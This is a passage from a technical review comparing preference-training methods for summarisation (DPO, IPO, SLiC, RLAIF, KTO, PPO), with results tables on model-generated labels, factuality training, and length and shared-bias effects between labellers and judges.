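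IPO could have an advantage online even if the losses perform equally well offline, because online sampling changes IPO's optimal solution, while DPO's stays the same if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The XSum experiment also used soft labels, whereas the labeller chose a winner in the other two studies. Either difference could have helped IPO. But IPO has led in only one of the three studies, with one judge and a hinge margin at the edge of the range tested, so it is too early to prefer it for online summarisation. A convincing test would try a wider range of hinge margins and have people compare the three models' summaries directly, at similar lengths.

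## Labels written by models, and training for faithful summaries

Human labels are slow to collect, and they usually record an overall judgement that may give little weight to invented details. Many summarisation experiments therefore use a model to label the pairs, choose the summary more faithful to the document as the preferred one, or do both. The loss can stay the same, because the only label it requires is which summary is preferred.

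### Model labels and human labels on Reddit posts

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared human and AI labels on the TL;DR data. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They gave PaLM 2-L a definition of a good summary, a post and two summaries, and asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing. They recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2", then repeated the comparison with the summaries in reverse order and averaged the results. If the model gave a summary 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, that summary's label was 0.7.

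These labels agreed with human ones 78.0% of the time, while people agree with each other an estimated 73% to 77% of the time. This does not show that the model labels better than a person, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on easier pairs, where the human labellers had been highly confident. Agreement fell to 73.8% with PaLM 2-S and 62.7% with PaLM 2-XS. The smallest model often ignored the content, choosing the same position in 56% of cases after the summaries were swapped, compared with 18% for PaLM 2-L.

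The researchers then trained one reward model on the model's labels and another on human labels, and used each to train a PaLM 2-XS summariser with a policy-gradient method. The reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on held-out human comparisons (79.3% against 74.2%), but human raters liked the two summarisers equally. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first system won, before and after correcting for length.

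| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Model labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Labels from PaLM 2-XS against SFT | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scores from PaLM 2-XS against SFT | 74% | 65% |

For the last row, the researchers dropped the reward model and had PaLM 2-XS score each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. This did better than first training a reward model on PaLM 2-XS's choices, perhaps because a reward model becomes less reliable as the summariser's output grows less like the text the reward model was trained on.

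Correcting for length removed more than half of each trained model's lead over the SFT model. The summaries averaged 164 characters with model labels, 161 with human labels and 132 for the SFT model. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length. The correction may go too far, since a longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post, but the 71% and 73% figures overstate the improvement at a given length.

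The correction also removes PaLM 2-L's slight apparent advantage over PaLM 2-XS as a labeller. Both then give 59%, despite a 15-point gap in their agreement with people. In another test, a better prompt for PaLM 2-L raised agreement only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but raters preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after the correction. Agreement with human labels is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a labeller will train a summariser.

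Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, a label from GPT-4 cost about $0.06 and one from a person $0.67. Their results support using model labels for general preference between summaries of short Reddit posts. However, they used reinforcement learning throughout, so their experiment does not show how switching to model labels would affect SLiC or DPO.

### What the labeller scores

Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, tested model labels with DPO on a much wider range of documents. They took 2,000 documents from each of seven datasets, including news, medical papers, government reports, interviews and meetings. Thirteen models, from BART to GPT-4-turbo, summarised them. After removing failed cases, the researchers scored about 125,000 document-summary pairs in four ways to create the FeedSum dataset.

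The most detailed method scores three qualities separately:

- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that the document supports.
- Completeness is the share of the document's key facts that the summary includes.
- Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

A summary's overall score is the average of its faithfulness, completeness and conciseness scores. For example, a summary with 75%, 66% and 25% scores 55% overall. To be the preferred output in a training pair, a summary needed at least 80%, or 4 out of 5 in the methods that used a five-point scale. The rejected summary of the same document had to score at least 20 percentage points lower, or at least one point lower on the five-point scale.

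Song and colleagues used each method to make 92,000 preference pairs, then trained Llama 3 8B on them with DPO. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with human scores, and the trained model's average score across the three qualities. The automatic averages come from a Llama 3 judge, and the human averages come from crowdworkers.

| Labeller | What it scored | Correlation with people | Automatic average | Human average |
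|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no preference training) | – | – | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Whole summary, one score | 0.36 | 62.8% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Whole summary, one score | 0.47 | 66.2% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Whole summary, three scores | 0.59 | 66.2% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Sentences and key facts | 0.65 | 73.5% | 87.9% |

A larger labeller helped, but asking it for three scores instead of one did not. Checking individual sentences and facts helped most, raising faithfulness from 90.2% to 98.0% according to the human raters, while labels from the 8-billion-parameter model lowered it to 86.8%. The best 8-billion-parameter summariser also beat an untrained Llama 3 70B, which averaged 80.1% with human raters.

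The detailed labels were more accurate, but they also produced different pairs. When Llama 3 70B gave three scores to whole summaries, 81% of the rejected summaries came from the three oldest models, BART, Pegasus and Flan-T5. With detailed scoring, 31% did. Training on the whole-summary pairs mostly teaches a model to avoid the mistakes of much weaker models, which Llama 3 probably wasn't making. The experiment does not separate the effect of the different pairs from the effect of more accurate labels.

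Training on one quality alone could harm others. Training on pairs chosen only for conciseness raised the automatic conciseness score from 45.0% to 89.2% but lowered completeness from 58.3% to 49.3%. Pairs chosen only for completeness lowered faithfulness from 86.4% to 84.6%. Training on faithfulness alone raised it to 94.2% and lowered completeness by less than a percentage point, although a model trained this way can avoid errors by leaving out anything difficult.

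#### Fine-tuning, DPO and other losses

Song and colleagues also used the detailed labels to compare DPO with other kinds of training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the datasets' human-written summaries and on the highest-scoring of the 13 models' summaries. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) is a preference loss that uses outputs individually labelled good or bad instead of pairs. The table gives the automatic scores.

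| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 77.4% | 49.6% | 66.6% |
| Fine-tuning on best model summaries | 89.4% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| DPO | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| KTO | 80.9% | 59.3% | 78.8% |
| PPO | 84.2% | 55.8% | 42.6% |

Only DPO improved all three. Fine-tuning on the best summaries lowered completeness and made the model copy more wording from the document. This agrees with the earlier SLiC-HF finding that rejected summaries add a lot to training, though here the two methods also used different numbers of summaries per document.

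The PPO result is less informative because the study compares two ways of using the labels as well as two algorithms. DPO used the 70-billion-parameter model's judgements directly, whereas PPO needed a separate reward model, which Song and colleagues built from Llama 3 8B. The study did not test SLiC or any other hinge loss.

DPO achieved most of its improvement with a small part of the dataset. Training on 13,000 pairs raised the average score by 7.5 points, compared with 10.3 points for all 92,000.

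### SLiC with an entailment score

Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues (2023) had already used SLiC to train for faithfulness in *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models*. They kept the raw hinge loss and KL regularisation of the 2022 method, but ranked candidates by an entailment score instead of by similarity to a reference text. The score is the probability that the summary follows from the document, as estimated by an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on a dataset of entailment problems. The researchers call the method SLiC-NLI, after natural language inference, another name for judging entailment.

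They applied it to T5-Large on five datasets. ForumSum contains about 4,000 forum conversations with human-written summaries. The next table gives the percentage of summaries that the entailment model accepted and the percentage that a majority of three human raters judged factual. "Length term" refers to a version with an added control on length.

| Dataset | Entailed: fine-tuned | SLiC-NLI | With length term | Factual (human): fine-tuned | SLiC-NLI | With length term |
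|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 48.5 | 80.0 | 74.2 | 67 | 85 | 82 |
| SAMSum | 73.0 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 88 | 93 | 91 |
| RedditTIFU-long | 69.1 | 85.8 | 80.9 | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| ForumSum | 73.0 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 92 | 89 | 94 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 92.6 | 94.6 | 94.2 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

On XSum, human raters found far fewer errors after training, and judged the new summaries factual much more often than the reference texts (60%). Zablotskaia and colleagues also trained a version of SLiC that ranked candidates by their similarity to the reference. It scored 51.9% on the entailment measure, compared with 80.0% for SLiC-NLI. Both versions used the same hinge loss, so this is good evidence that what a model learns from SLiC depends largely on the ranking signal.

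The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. Each human evaluation used 100 documents, so differences of a few points could be chance. The human factuality score fell on ForumSum without the length term, and average quality on RedditTIFU-long went from 3.19 to 3.18, although Zablotskaia and colleagues say calibration improved factuality and quality consistently.

#### The costs in ROUGE, length and repetition

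SLiC-NLI made summaries longer and more repetitive. Each cell in this table gives the results for fine-tuning, SLiC-NLI, and SLiC-NLI with the length term, in that order.

| Dataset | ROUGE-1 | Average length | Repeated tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 44.0 / 38.2 / 40.1 | 17.8 / 18.6 / 15.7 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.3 |
| SAMSum | 51.0 / 46.4 / 49.8 | 18.6 / 30.0 / 20.6 | 2.0 / 5.3 / 1.7 |
| RedditTIFU-long | 27.5 / 27.4 / 27.4 | 14.5 / 18.9 / 15.4 | 0.7 / 3.8 / 2.2 |
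| ForumSum | 40.3 / 38.7 / 40.8 | 31.7 / 38.1 / 30.6 | 7.9 / 18.5 / 8.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 42.4 / 40.8 / 41.6 | 51.1 / 66.5 / 63.6 | 2.7 / 15.7 / 6.1 |

The fall in ROUGE on XSum matters little, because so many of its references contain unsupported facts. The repetition is a real defect. A model can lengthen a summary by repeating a sentence that the document supports without lowering its entailment score, because the repetition adds no errors. On SAMSum's validation set, a gentler setting gave half the gain in entailment with almost no change in ROUGE or length, so some of the drawbacks come from using too strong a setting. The paper describes these settings as weights, but its formula uses the same symbol for the margin, so they are hard to compare with the margins in other SLiC experiments.

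The length term multiplies each candidate's log-likelihood by α × f, where α is a constant and

f(y) = 1 − |1 − length(y) / length(reference)|

A candidate as long as the reference has f = 1, and one that is 50% longer has f = 0.5. When a summary's length differs from the reference's, the loss therefore raises its likelihood less if it is preferred, but also lowers its likelihood less if it is rejected. For a candidate more than twice as long as the reference, f is negative, so the loss lowers the likelihood of a preferred summary, as intended, but raises that of a rejected one. Despite this flaw, the term reduced repetition on every dataset.

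Training also improved calibration in SLiC's original sense. The rank correlation between log-likelihood and entailment score across beam search outputs rose from 0.16 to 0.31, making likelihood a better but still weak sign of consistency.

### Factuality training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on faithful summaries mostly uses DPO, and the studies differ mainly in how they make the preference pairs. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) needs no labeller. It uses the reference text as the preferred output and a deliberately corrupted summary as the rejected one. A fine-tuned model generates the corrupted summary, but each token has a fixed chance, usually about 50%, of coming instead from a model that is not given the document. The resulting text is fluent but contains details that the document does not support.

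AlignScore measures how well a document supports its summary. With Llama 2 7B, SCOPE raised the average score from 56.3 to 65.1 on XSum, from 80.7 to 83.7 on SAMSum and from 46.9 to 58.2 on medical articles from PubMed. GPT-4 judged SCOPE's XSum summaries more faithful than those from ordinary fine-tuning in 61% of comparisons and less faithful in 36%. The method still depends on the quality of the reference texts, because it uses them as the preferred outputs.

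When the rejected summaries were corrupted too little, they resembled the model's normal output, and training lowered the likelihood of both summaries in each pair until the model began to repeat itself. This is another case of likelihood displacement. When the rejected summaries were corrupted too much, the pairs were easy to tell apart and the model learned little.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) deliberately pair very similar summaries, such as the two most likely results of beam search. They score each summary with two automatic factuality measures and keep only the pairs on which the measures agree, which removes about 30% of the data. BART's AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 on XSum, and Llama 3.2 3B's rose from 91.4 to 93.5 on TL;DR. They saw no collapse in training,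 so similar wording does not by itself make a pair harmful. They call their loss DPO, although the formula they print has no reference model.

They also found that ordinary preference training can make summaries less faithful. RLHF on the human TL;DR labels lowered AlignScore from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J, and from 91.4 to 90.2 for Llama 3.2. These labels reflect overall preference, so annotators can favour a summary with an attractive but unsupported detail.

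DPO may help less when the model is larger. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) made rejected summaries by replacing names and other facts with false ones and adding unsupported information. They compared DPO with fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes.

| Parameters | Faithfulness: fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.93 | 0.93 |
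| 7 billion | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The larger models had little room to improve on this measure, and may rarely make crude errors like those in the rejected summaries. A benefit could still appear with harder documents or subtler errors. DPO variants with three rejected summaries for each preferred one did no better than standard DPO.

#### Where SLiC and GRPO fit

None of this recent work trains with SLiC. Duong and colleagues cite SLiC and SLiC-NLI as earlier work but do not compare against them. They did try ORPO in place of DPO, with similar results, but only on a task that turns tables into sentences. The other three DPO studies also leave SLiC out of their main comparisons. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether a hinge loss would do better or worse than DPO on these factuality pairs.

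Reinforcement learning is the main alternative. GRPO can use each summary's factuality score directly as a reward, without turning the scores into pairs. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models this way to write long factual texts, though not summaries. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses GRPO for summaries, but rewards them for covering the right topics at a suitable length, not for factuality. *MaxIM* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to summaries that a model updates as new information arrives. Its reward includes consistency, but gives more weight to whether the summary keeps enough information for later use.

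Pairs still have some practical advantages. Two factuality measures may use different scales, but each can be used to rank the summaries in a pair, so no one has to decide how to weight the scores. In early experiments, Ye and colleagues also used the scores directly as rewards, and the models often lost the ability to summarise unless both the summariser and the scoring model were large.

### When the labeller and the judge share a bias

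A model that labels the training pairs may favour long summaries, confident wording or some kinds of error. If the same model or a close relative then judges the results, it will count these as improvements. This may have happened with the raw hinge, which scored high with its own ranker and low with a prompted judge. Human ratings can check for this, and the studies above give mixed results.

The SLiC-NLI experiments used the same entailment model to rank the candidates and to score the final summaries. On RedditTIFU-long, the entailment score rose by 17 points after training, while human ratings of factuality rose by 3. On XSum, the gains were 31 and 18 points. The two measures are on different scales, and people already judged most of the Reddit summaries factual before training, but the entailment score alone would still exaggerate the benefit.

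FeedSum had a similar overlap, because Llama 3 was used both to produce the detailed labels and to score the results on the same criteria. The method using detailed labels beat the next-best method by 7.3 points in Llama 3's scores and 5.9 in human scores. Scores from GPT-4o, which belongs to a different model family, showed the same overall trends. Shared bias therefore explains little of this result, although the human evaluation covered only 70 documents per model. That evaluation also used the same three criteria, so it does not show that readers would prefer the summaries overall.

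Ye and colleagues used different measures for labelling and evaluation, which is safer, though one of their labelling measures checks entailment much as AlignScore does. They also had ChatGPT compare the summaries' overall quality. On TL;DR, it chose the fine-tuned models' summaries over the factuality-trained models' in 53% to 59% of comparisons, and the RLHF models' in 57% to 61%. Its explanations suggested that it chose them for their extra detail, whereas the factuality-trained models left out details they might get wrong. A judge that favours detail could make a more faithful summariser look worse.

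Replacing the model judge with people does not remove the problem, because people often prefer longer summaries too. Human raters judged the summaries in the RLAIF study, and correcting for length removed more than half of the lead over SFT. The pattern was similar for SLiC-NLI on SAMSum. Average quality rose from 3.41 to 3.94 without the length term but only to 3.54 with it, although raters found the two versions almost equally factual. The longer summaries may have contained more useful information, so the preference for them may not be purely a bias.

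None of these studies isolates the effect of using the same model as labeller and judge. To do that, researchers could train two copies of a summariser, each on labels from a different, unrelated model, then have both models and a group of people judge summaries of similar length. If each model favoured the summariser trained on its own labels more than people did, the difference would measure the shared bias.

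Controlling length in the training pairs is easier. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which trains models to answer questions rather than summarise, accepts a DPO pair only if the preferred response's length is within 10% of the rejected one's. This stops the labels from rewarding length directly, but it may not be enough, because preferred summaries in the TL;DR data were only slightly longer than rejected ones and DPO still learned to write summaries about twice as long.
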